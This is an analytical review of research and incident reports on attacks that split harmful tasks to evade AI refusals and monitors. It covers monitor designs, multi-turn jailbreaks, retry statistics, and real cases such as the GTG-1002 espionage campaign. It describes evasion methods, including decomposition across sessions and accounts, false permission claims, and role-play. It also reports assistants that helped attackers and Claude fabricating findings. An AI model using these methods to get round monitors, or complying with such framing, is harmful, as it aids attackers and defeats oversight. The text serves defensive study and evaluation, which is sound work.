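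*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) used hard exercises from Cybench, a set of security competition problems whose answers a program can check. The attacker was a team of AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. The open model gpt-oss-120b supervised copies of the stronger GPT-5.2, which did the individual jobs without being given the overall goal. On its own, gpt-oss-120b solved none of the exercises, but with GPT-5.2's help it solved between 36.7% and 40.0%.

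This is strong evidence that the weaker model gained from the stronger one, but it does not show that splitting the task overcame refusals. Brown and colleagues treated competition exercises as forbidden in the experiment and noted that a real service would not necessarily refuse them. The obstacle in their study was their own monitor, designed to distinguish security exercises from ordinary software work.

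*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger models give more help to attackers who split a harmful task across sessions. The same unguarded model split each of 600 harmful goals into five questions and later combined the answers. The researchers varied only the model that answered the questions. Four language models then compared the combined results in pairs and chose the one that would help more with the harmful goal. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, they generally chose the results based on the larger models' answers.

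The models also answered most of the questions. Across eight models, about 90% of replies contained no refusal, 7% a partial refusal and 3% a complete refusal. GPT-5.2 refused completely in 1.8% of cases and partly in 19.2%, but it still did well in the comparisons. A partial refusal may show that a model noticed a risk, but the rest of the reply can still be useful to the attacker.

However, these comparisons show which model helped more but not how much the combining model could have done alone. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that human experts would need to check the judgments before anyone could treat them as evidence of real harmful capability.

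They also give a theoretical reason to expect an effect of scale. Let R be the probability that k answers from a model combine into something forbidden, and R* the same probability for answers drawn from the distribution that the training data reflects. Let Δ be the model's average excess loss, a measure of how far its answers are from that distribution. They prove that

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2).

If larger models have a smaller Δ, the theorem puts a tighter limit on how far their risk can differ from R*. It does not imply that a larger model's risk is closer to R* than a smaller model's, or that it is higher. The bound is also loose. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so with five answers the bound is informative only if Δ is below 0.4 for a whole answer, and a long answer can easily exceed that.

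The newest strong models in these three studies of attacks on refusals and monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, are older than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The experiments also did not test whether a company would notice the traffic and close the account, or whether warning signs from one chat would affect the next. Their success rates may therefore be higher than an attacker would achieve against a current service with all its safeguards on. But a persistent attacker may do better than the experiments did, because researchers or their models chose the splits and often allowed only a few questions per task.

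### Monitors that watch a whole conversation

The simplest stateful defence against splitting is a sequential monitor, a separate model that reads a conversation as it grows and judges the requests together. Chen Yueh-Han and others built an inexpensive one, along with DecomposedHarm, a dataset of harmful tasks split into requests that seem harmless. Researchers now often use both for comparison.

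In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) turned 582 harmful and 583 benign sequences from DecomposedHarm into full transcripts of an AI agent at work. The harmful sequences had three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. An open model, Gemma 4, wrote the agent's replies and simulated its tool outputs. In another version, the researchers inserted unrelated benign requests between the harmful ones.

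They compared 17 monitor configurations, some of which judged what people had asked for and others what the agent was doing. The monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on split tasks, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful conversation had a 95% chance of getting a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

The monitors were much worse at choosing when to intervene. Pramod and colleagues define a "harm window" that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. A flag before the window interrupts an agent that has done nothing wrong yet, and a flag after it comes too late. Every monitor placed its flags poorly on split tasks, even though the window typically lasted ten messages. A monitor can have a high AUC despite this failure because AUC doesn't measure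 when the flag appears.

The benchmark also allows a monitor to flag up to 10% of benign conversations. At that rate, a service with a million benign conversations a day would have to stop or review 100,000 of them. The limit may suit a small deployment with human reviewers, but it is too high for automatic blocking on a popular chatbot.

All of these monitors work only if the parts appear in one conversation. Brown and colleagues compared split attacks within a single context to attacks spread across different user accounts, using the same difficult exercises and the same monitor. At modest rates of false alarms, the monitor caught essentially every single-context attack but only about 20% of the distributed ones. A distributed attack could also take more than twice as many actions before the monitor detected it.

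This comparison comes closest to testing whether switching instances helps an attacker evade detection. The result suggests that switching helps a great deal when the monitor sees one context at a time. But one attack used a team of agents and the other worked within a single conversation, so separating the contexts may not account for the whole difference.

### Linking requests across chats and accounts

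If a user splits a task over several chats on one account, the company can collect the requests and judge them together. In their biology study, Brown and colleagues first tested detectors without this history. They asked Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, to distinguish parts of refused questions from parts of questions that guarded models normally answer. Its AUC was 0.60, little better than guessing, compared with 0.71 for jailbreak prompts. Training it on examples of the attacks raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

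They then tried to identify harmful users instead of harmful requests. Their monitor keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests, because keeping only the latest ones would lose older clues. A language model then judges these requests as a group. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the judge's ability to reason over the collected requests seems to matter. Large numbers of harmless requests still caused many more false alarms.

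This defence depends on the company being able to trace all the requests to one user. The three defences in the next table link requests by their content, so they don't depend on this.

| Defence | Where it looks for related requests | Harmful cases caught | Benign cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering monitor | Recent activity from all accounts | 65.8% of attacks | 1.47% of conversations |
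| TwinGate | Past requests from all users | More than 76% of tasks | Less than 0.2% of requests |
| Retrieval and classification | A stored collection of past queries | 76.5% of queries | No rate given; 91.2% of flags were correct |

These figures can't be used to rank the three defences, because each comes from a different dataset and counts different things. In the first row, an "attack" may consist of many conversations, and it counts as caught if the monitor blocks at least one harmful request. In the last row, each query is scored separately.

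The clustering monitor from Brown and colleagues' 2026 study gives each new request a suspicion score and groups it with similar activity from other accounts. If a group accumulates enough moderately suspicious material, a language model examines several of the contexts together to check whether they belong to one attack. Most requests never reach this last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

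The researchers hid attacks in simulated traffic from coding assistants and web chats. With 100 times as much benign as harmful traffic, the clustering monitor caught 65.8% of attacks, while an ordinary monitor with the same rate of false blocks caught 55%. With ten times as much benign traffic, one setting of the clustering monitor caught at least 81.1%, while the ordinary monitor caught 75.0% at a similar rate of false blocks. The clustering monitor did modestly better in these tests. The ordinary monitor also did much better here than the 20% in the earlier comparison, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the test and the threshold.

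Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and groups. They found ways to scatter related requests over several groups and to make suspicious material persist long enough to cause false alarms, and Brown and colleagues revised the design in response. The monitor also proved unexpectedly good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop a jailbreak tend to try many variants, which resemble one another even when they come from different accounts. Brown and colleagues conclude that a determined attacker can still hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

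Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, assume that the service knows nothing about who sent a request. Their system converts each request into two lists of numbers. The first represents the request's wording, and the second comes from a model the researchers trained to place parts of the same harmful task close together, even when the parts concern different subjects. If the wording nearly matches an earlier request, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise, it blocks the request if the second list is close enough to the second list of any request in its history.

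The dataset contains 3.62 million requests, including parts of 8,681 harmful tasks and about 250,000 benign ones. The same three models split both kinds of task, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising a model's writing style. TwinGate caught more than 76% of unseen harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. A sequential monitor that read a window of recent requests blocked more than 10% of benign requests. The comparison puts the sequential monitor at a disadvantage because it was designed to read one user's conversation, not a mixture of everyone's.

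A catch means TwinGate blocked at least one part of a harmful task. On average, the first block came at position 2.65, so the attacker had already received one or two answers. One block may be enough to stop a task that needs every part, but when partial answers are useful, as in the biology experiment, the attacker may already have learned much of what they wanted.

Attackers who adapted to TwinGate had limited success. An automated splitting attack succeeded about 99% of the time without a defence and about 9% of the time against TwinGate. An attacker with complete knowledge of the system succeeded 18% of the time. Further attempts did not help, because TwinGate could compare each new request with the ones that had failed.

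When attacks are rare, even a low rate of false blocks can produce many false alarms for each attack caught. Suppose a service receives a million benign requests and parts of 100 harmful tasks. If TwinGate catches 76% of the harmful tasks and wrongly blocks 0.2% of the benign requests, it would disrupt 76 harmful tasks and block 2,000 benign requests.

In the retrieval defence of Liao and colleagues, a small model searches the stored queries for those most likely to serve the same goal as the new one. A language model then judges whether the goal behind the group is harmful. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the defence caught 49.5% of harmful queries when it retrieved one related query and 76.5% when it retrieved five. Giving the judge five queries known to belong to the same task raised this only to 77.5%, so better retrieval would have added little in that test.

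Retrieval was less accurate when the collection contained similar queries with other purposes. In a store with 50,000 requests from real users, the top result belonged to the right task 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% after the researchers added five similar but unrelated queries for each one under test. Accuracy was lowest for harmful tasks, which the defence most needs to find. In the hardest condition, it ranged from 51.3% to 62.2% across the retrieval models compared.

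Liao and colleagues report the share of flags that were correct, which depends on how common harmful queries are in the test. If a test were divided evenly between harmful and benign queries, a defence that caught 76.5% of the harmful ones, with 91.2% of its flags correct, would wrongly flag about 7% of the benign ones. If only one query in a thousand were harmful, about 1% of the same defence's flags would be correct. The company would also have to store and search sensitive conversations, and it would still miss any parts the user sent to another company. Liao and colleagues present the method as a way to select cases for review, which seems more realistic than automatic blocking.

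Sun, who also led the TwinGate project, and colleagues later included the published system among the eight workable defences in their study of unlinkable identities. This test was harder because benign users asked for the same operations as the attackers. No defence within both caps on false blocks brought attack success below 97.64%, so TwinGate must have either exceeded a cap or let nearly every attack through. The tested version truncated long requests, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

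The training and test data suggest another explanation. TwinGate's harmful requests came from collections of harmful tasks and its benign ones from general instructions, so the two probably differed in subject matter. TwinGate may have learned to recognise subjects common in harmful tasks, which would work well until many honest users asked about them too.

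## Experiments on long conversations and repeated attempts

Many people who open a new chat resend the whole request that the model has just refused, rather than splitting up the task, and this time they get an answer. The model may answer because the new chat has a different context or because its choice of words is partly random. If the context made the difference, other people should get the same result by changing it in the same way. If it was chance, the user only needed to keep repeating the request.

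### How earlier messages change a reply

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write a chatbot's reply at turn t as

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁),

where M is the model, qₜ is the user's latest message and Hₜ₋₁ is everything both sides wrote before it. A question about picking a lock reads differently after a discussion of locksmith exams than after a description of a neighbour's house. In a jailbreak that runs over several messages, the early ones establish a harmless purpose and a cooperative tone, and the harmful aim becomes explicit only later. By then the model may have accepted part of the framing.

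The best-known explanation for this weakness comes from *Jailbroken*, a study of single prompts by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023). Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these goals can conflict, which Wei and colleagues called "competing objectives". A user can word a request so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless instruction or breaking off a text that was leading to an answer. When Wei and colleagues replaced the decisive instructions with neutral or opposite ones, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

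Their second cause was "mismatched generalisation". A model learns from far more varied text than its safety training covers, so it can understand some kinds of request that it never learned to refuse. Attacks based on these two causes succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts tested, though any on-topic reply counted as a success, whatever its quality.

Both causes extend naturally to long conversations, although Wei and colleagues did not test any. After ten helpful replies, another helpful reply is the likely continuation. And if safety training consists mostly of short exchanges, a long conversation falls outside what that training covered. The first argument also implies that another refusal is likely after a refusal, so a new chat might help just by removing the refusal from the context. None of the experiments below isolates this predicted effect.

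Later work supports this account but does not settle it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives evidence for the second cause using compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model resists individually. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

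OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages eventually gives an answer that goes against the safeguards. The admission is credible because it embarrassed the company, but it included no figures. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* later reported OpenAI's claim that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. OpenAI measured this itself, and the figure concerns mental health, not requests for dangerous information.

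If safeguards weaken as a chat gets longer, opening a new chat should usually strengthen them again. Length therefore helps a user who stays in one chat and escalates. It can't explain why someone whose first message was refused got an answer in a new chat.

### Cisco's tests of closed models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of single prompts with conversations. It comes from Cisco, which sells AI security products and so benefits when models look vulnerable. The researchers tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also ran 6,986 attacks in conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against seven of the models.

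| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |

Eight of the 15 models had a gap of more than 15 percentage points between the two tests. Five of them did worse in conversations, but all three of Amazon's Nova models did much better. A low score on single prompts was therefore a poor guide to how a model would perform in a conversation.

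Success rates depended much more on the model than on the type of attack. Across all models, average success rates for the five main attack types ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play, but within each type the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 90 percentage points apart. Attacks in conversations succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against its smaller versions, Mini and Nano, which fits the argument of Wei and colleagues that making models bigger will not by itself solve the problem. Success rates against Grok were about 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on, in which the model works through a problem before it answers.

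A Cisco study from November 2025 found a more uniform pattern in eight models with public weights. According to CFO Dive, the models were two to ten times as vulnerable in conversations as to single prompts. DIGIT reported that the highest attack success rate was 92.78%, against Mistral Large-2.

Several features of the newer study limit what we can conclude from it about conversations themselves. Conley and Chang chose prompts partly because they were difficult for models, and they tested the models without the filters of a finished product. The single prompts and the conversations were also different sets of attacks, so one set may have been harder for models to resist.

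Conley and Chang count individual attacks, but each conversation contains about 4.8 attacks on average, and those attacks may not be independent. If all of GPT-5.4's roughly 466 attacks were independent, the margin of error around its 24.68% result would be about four percentage points. If attacks in the same conversation always succeeded or failed together, the sample would effectively be about 97 conversations, and the margin would be nearly nine points. GPT-5.4's rise from 2.74% is far too large for this to explain, but the small differences between the more resistant models, such as 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12.18% for GPT-5.4 Mini, mean little.

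### What extra attempts can explain

A conversation also gives an attacker more chances. The retry baseline shows how much difference that could make. Suppose a request succeeds with probability p each time someone sends it, and that each attempt is independent of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

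1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a success probability of p = 5%, the probability that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

| Attempts | p = 1% | p = 3% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% | 99% |

By this formula, about ten independent attempts at GPT-5.4's single-prompt success rate of 2.74% would match its 24.68% rate in conversations. For Gemini 3 Pro, six or seven attempts would be enough. This doesn't prove that retries caused the increase, but Conley and Chang can't rule it out because they report no test that gave single prompts an equal number of attempts. Success against the Nova models fell by 26 to 35 points in conversations, which suggests that retries don't explain all the results, since extra attempts alone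 could not lower the success rate. Either the context made these models more likely to refuse or the attacks used in conversations were less effective against them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of extra attempts more directly. They ran five published multi-message jailbreak methods on 159 harmful tasks and four models, including GPT-5. In one condition, each method used its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges. In the other, all five had at most ten exchanges and three retries per message and could not restart a failed conversation.

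Under the tighter limits, the three methods that relied on going back, restarting or changing plan after a failure lost between 12 and 36 percentage points. The other two, which escalate gradually, changed by between −7.5 and +5 points. So part of the advantage reported for some methods came from making more attempts, while gradual escalation kept most of its effect with few attempts.

Random variation also accounted for some of the success that attackers attribute to clever planning. Zhang and colleagues compared two methods. One used a different planned strategy in each run, while the other repeated a single strategy and relied on chance variation in the conversation. After enough runs, the two had similar success rates.

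The rule for counting successes also affected the results. One method succeeded on 71.1% of tasks against GPT-5 when its own judge, a language model, graded the replies. When Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree, the figure fell to 12.0%. Under both this stricter rule and the tighter limits, the best method succeeded on 25.2% of tasks against GPT-5.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of jailbreak methods. Against the small open model Vicuna-7B, a method that repeatedly rewrites a request led one based on fictional scenarios by 32 points. When they allowed each method five responses, the rewriting method trailed by 50 points. They had also simplified the rewriting method's search, so the number of responses may not account for the whole reversal.

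None of these experiments compares a conversation with the same number of plain, separate requests. *MultiBreak* (2026) comes closer, because it gives single prompts and conversations one attempt each at the same harmful aims. The conversations succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. This is the best evidence here that a conversation does more than allow retries. However, the benchmark grouped its conversations by the number of turns a successful jailbreak had needed, which may have favoured the conversations, and a different system wrote the single prompts.

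An earlier comparison, *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), also ran each prompt only once. According to the paper, chance may have affected the size of the gap it found between single prompts and conversations, but is unlikely to explain all of it. The same seems true of the later results. Context matters, especially when requests escalate gradually, but published success rates often combine its effect with that of extra attempts.

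### How often the same request gets a different answer

The retry baseline depends on p, which researchers can measure only by repeating requests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent each of 876 harmful requests 20 times to each of four open models. The 20 runs used five random seeds, which fix the model's random choices, at each of four temperatures, which control how random those choices are. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer.

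Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one kind of label over the 20 replies. At temperature 0, 5% to 12% of requests still changed label, even though a model at that setting always chooses the most likely next word and should in principle repeat itself exactly. These changes came partly from small rounding differences in the hardware and partly from inconsistency in the judge. At the highest temperature, the share was about 13% to 24%.

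Changes of label were often modest, since a shift from a refusal to a partial answer also counted. Most requests got the same label every time, and the variation was concentrated in borderline cases. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. 89% of requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

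Twenty repetitions can also miss a rare success, since a request that succeeds 1% of the time has only an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues therefore sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times, using the same wording each time. They set the temperature to 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. None of the requests had succeeded on a single attempt. Half succeeded at least once in 100 attempts, according to a language model that judged how specific and convincing the replies were.

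If p were the same for all 50 requests, a value of about 0.7% would be enough to produce that result. A test with one attempt per request would then find no successes about 70% of the time. Such a test can therefore miss a weakness that a user would find by trying repeatedly.

The choice of judge can inflate such figures. When Nguyen and colleagues counted every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, the success rate over 100 attempts was 100%, but the replies included incoherent and irrelevant text. In another of their tests, against Vicuna-7B, 31 of 50 selected replies to requests in less common languages merely translated the request back into English. More careful judges also make mistakes, and more attempts make a false success more likely. A judge that wrongly counts 0.5% of harmless replies as successes has about a 39% chance of reporting at least one success in 100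 attempts, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

Neither study shows how often a current frontier model changes its answer. The models Larsen tested had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and Llama 2-7B dates from 2023. The two studies show that answers vary and how to measure the variation, but their percentages don't transfer to Claude or ChatGPT.

### One average hides different requests

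A published success rate can be used as p to calculate the effect of repeated attempts only if every request has about the same chance of success. Suppose a model answers 5% of harmful requests when a researcher sends each one once. If every request has a 5% chance, 64% of them will succeed within 20 attempts. But if the model always answers one request in twenty and never answers the others, the rate stays at 5% however often anyone asks. The refusal rate from OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra also doesn't show whether the chance was similar for every request.

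Reality usually lies between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p varies from request to request according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that succeed at least once is then approximately

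1 − C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so further attempts help slowly.

In one of their simulations, α is 0.4 and β is 4, which makes the average p about 9%. If every request had that probability, 85% would succeed within 20 attempts. With the variation included, about 52% would. Using an average in the simple formula always overstates the success rate when requests differ, and this applies to the calculation for Cisco's figures above.

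Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates after 1,000, with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler prediction method. They also compared two jailbreak methods against GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one that did better on the first attempt had fallen behind by the fifteenth. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

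### Attempts within one chat

The simple formula also assumes independence, which fails when a user asks again in the same chat. The second request arrives in a context that contains the first request and the refusal. The probability that all k attempts fail is then

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ),

where p₂ is the chance that the second attempt succeeds after the first has failed, p₃ the chance that the third succeeds after two failures, and so on. These chances can move in either direction. Suppose p₁ is 5% and the first refusal makes the model more cautious, so that each later attempt has a 1% chance. Twenty attempts then succeed with probability 22%. If the user instead learns from each refusal, or the growing conversation wears down the safeguards, and each later attempt has a 10% chance, the probability is 87%. Independent attempts at 5% would give 64%.

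Opening a new chat for each attempt makes the simple formula fit better but doesn't guarantee that it holds. Memory features and account controls can link the attempts, and the user may reword the request each time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that near-identical repeats, independently varied prompts and attacks that adapt to the replies produce different curves, so a single formula can't describe them all.

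### When nobody reports the failures

Suppose a user posts screenshots of a refusal in one chat and a full answer to the same request in a new one, without saying how many chats came between them. If the screenshots are genuine, they show that the model can give that answer, which matters if the answer is dangerous. But they provide very little evidence about whether starting a new chat helped.

Suppose a new chat might raise the chance of success from 5% to 50%. If the user tried once and succeeded, that result favours the effect by a factor of ten. But if the user made 20 attempts and would have posted any success, at least one success was almost certain with the effect and 64% likely without it, so the posted success favours the effect by a factor of only about 1.6.

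The unreported failures can also be other people's. If 1,000 users each try a request once and it succeeds 1% of the time, about ten will get an answer. Each of them can truthfully post that a new chat worked on the first attempt, while the rest have little reason to post. A reader who sees only those ten posts might wrongly conclude that the method is reliable.

A full count of attempts would let readers compare the success with the retry baseline, but it would not identify the cause. If the first chat was long and the second was empty, the success might depend on the difference in context. To tell whether the context or the retrying explains it, someone would have to repeat the request many times in both settings.

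## Logs and investigations of real misuse

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tasks and played the attackers. People with real criminal or military aims also leave records, on their own computers and on AI companies' servers. These records can show whether anyone splits tasks or switches models outside the laboratory. They are much less useful for estimating how often this succeeds, because nobody counts all the attempts or repeats the job without the technique.

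### Prompt logs from offenders' machines

AI coding assistants save a log of the user's prompts on the user's computer. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, collected such logs from machines running tools that included Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and published its findings on 4 August 2026. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), hackers had accidentally exposed the files online. Cisco has the same commercial interest here as in its tests of closed models, but no obvious reason to favour one of these assistants over another.

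Talos concluded that the safeguards gave little protection. Users most often claimed to have permission, for example by saying they owned the target system or were taking part in a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. In many cases the assistant asked for no proof. Talos found no elaborate jailbreaks, but it did find users who split risky work over several sessions and files, and it calls this an effective way around the safeguards.

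Talos's most detailed example of splitting is Hephaestus, a toolkit for automated break-ins. The operators divided each campaign among more than a dozen specialised AI agents and gave none of them the whole objective. They broke into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos found almost no sign of refusals, as the composition argument would predict, and attributes this to the splitting.

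That explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by giving the same models the whole task at once. Elsewhere in the logs, models often did openly offensive work when the user just claimed to have permission, so they might have helped with the whole task anyway. Talos also doesn't name the models the toolkit ran on, and some models that people run on their own computers have no safeguards to bypass.

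The effect of a permission claim is easier to see because one log contains the assistant's judgement before and after the claim. A man was building a system to send messages to a huge collection of old email addresses. The assistant called the plan "phishing-adjacent" because the recipients might have no relationship with the sender. When he replied that they were former users of his site, the assistant dropped its objection, even though his claim was inconsistent with the names of his data files. Another user, who ran a fraud operation, saved a permission claim in the assistant's memory, so every new session began with the statement that all targets were approved in advance.

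In another case from the logs, a Spanish-speaking user who was attacking apps on Telegram spent a long time trying to persuade a model that kept objecting, then switched to an "uncensored" model that did the work quickly. At least once, the user's AI agent copied an app's database of more than 1,300 users. This wasn't a jailbreak of the first model, because its refusal held, but it shows that one model's refusal can achieve little when another model is good enough for the job.

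Assistants also kept to other refusals. They asked some users for written authorisation before testing a company's systems, and one declined to make a form for stealing passwords. But in another case, an assistant began to object only after it had built a working basic version of a tool for flooding websites with traffic, for a user with little understanding of programming. Talos doesn't report how many logs it read or what share of requests the assistants refused, so its verdict on the safeguards is a judgement about these cases, not a measured rate.

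Talos also found that the user's skill largely limited what the assistant could achieve. Experts built sophisticated tools, while novices ended up with crude ones that they couldn't improve. Even when an assistant cooperated, it did not always succeed. One fairly junior security tester had an assistant try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, and none of them worked. The man with the email system spent much of his time getting the assistant to fix faults it had introduced.

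This finding fits the earlier point that splitting a task requires the user to know its parts. But the logs don't show what any of these people could have done without AI, so investigators can't use them to separate the model's contribution from the user's.

Anthropic seems to disagree with Talos about skill, but only partly. It studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the line between low-risk and high-risk users was "no longer technical skill but orchestration", meaning how they organise AI agents to work together. But orchestration is also a skill, and Anthropic was comparing how dangerous users were, whereas Talos was describing how far they got.

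In a separate case, the research group OpenAnalysis recovered logs of more than 1,000 AI agent sessions from a compromised server, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft*. The attacker made real break-ins look like authorised tests, which supports Talos's account of permission claims.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known case of splitting comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it.

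People chose the targets. The group's software then had Claude divide each attack into small technical tasks and assign them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the agents' contexts didn't include the wider purpose. The software kept track of the attack, collected results from many sessions and used them to decide what to request next. The group therefore both split the task and used a program to carry output from one instance to another.

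Besides splitting tasks, the operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part. The report doesn't compare splitting with and without the false story, so the campaign shows only that the combination worked. A simple claim of permission was often enough in the Talos logs, so the story may have mattered more than the splitting.

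Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

The percentage describes how the labour was divided, not uplift. People still decided when to move from scouting to attack, whether to use stolen passwords and what data to take. Most of the tools were standard and open-source. A well-resourced state group might have managed the same intrusions without Claude, though probably more slowly or with more staff.

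Claude was also unreliable. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as by claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Public jailbreak claims need similar checking, because a model that stops refusing may still give wrong answers.

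The individual tasks got past Claude's refusals. The sustained activity triggered detection, but only after the campaign was under way. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

Anthropic's report names no victims and lists no technical indicators, such as server addresses, that other security teams could look for in their own records. Readers therefore have to trust Anthropic about who the attackers were, how many intrusions succeeded and how much Claude did. Admitting that its safeguards had failed went against the company's interests, but it served those interests to present Claude as highly capable and argue that the same abilities make it "crucial for cyber defense". The report adds that attackers probably use other companies' models in the same way, although Anthropic could see only the use of Claude.

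Anthropic faced a similar complaint in September 2026, when it published a much longer report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). An X user quoted in The National (2026) wrote that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The objection is weaker here, because the newer report lists domains, addresses and accounts for many of its cases. Some cases also overlap with outside work, such as Microsoft's earlier description of a method that one espionage group used to infect hotel guests' devices. Outside investigators can confirm that an operation existed, but only Anthropic and the offenders can see what Claude refused or supplied.

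### Splitting over sessions and accounts

The September report comes closest to a real-world comparison of direct and split requests. An Iranian user, using free accounts in 16 one-person organisations, wanted tools for phishing and for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The user also broke projects into harmless-looking web-development jobs, and Anthropic admits its safeguards worked "less consistently" when the work came in later, smaller sessions.

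This is consistent with the direction of the effect in the experiments but doesn't establish its size, because Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split requests. A fall in refusals from 90% to 80% would fit its description as well as a fall to 10%. The split requests may also have concerned different or less harmful parts of the project.

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a similar case. A Russian-speaking user, probably linked to criminal groups, wanted malware for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. ChatGPT refused the direct requests, so the user asked for separate pieces of code and worked on them across several accounts and conversations. OpenAI thinks the user then assembled the pieces elsewhere, but it couldn't verify this. It found no evidence that ChatGPT gave the user any ability that public sources didn't already offer.

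If OpenAI is right, splitting got past the refusals without giving the user meaningful uplift, so the case would not count as a jailbreak in the strict sense. But OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and its short account doesn't describe a test of what the user could have done with public sources alone.

In one case from Anthropic's September report, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group ran several instances at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. It also hid what the software was for and split the work so that no single session revealed the full purpose. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

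Giving instances different roles is not suspicious in itself, since ordinary programmers do the same with AI agents. The concealment is better evidence of evasion. The case shows a serious attempt at misuse, but Claude's contribution is uncertain because the group already had relevant expertise and hardware, and Anthropic had only a limited view of the rest of the programme.

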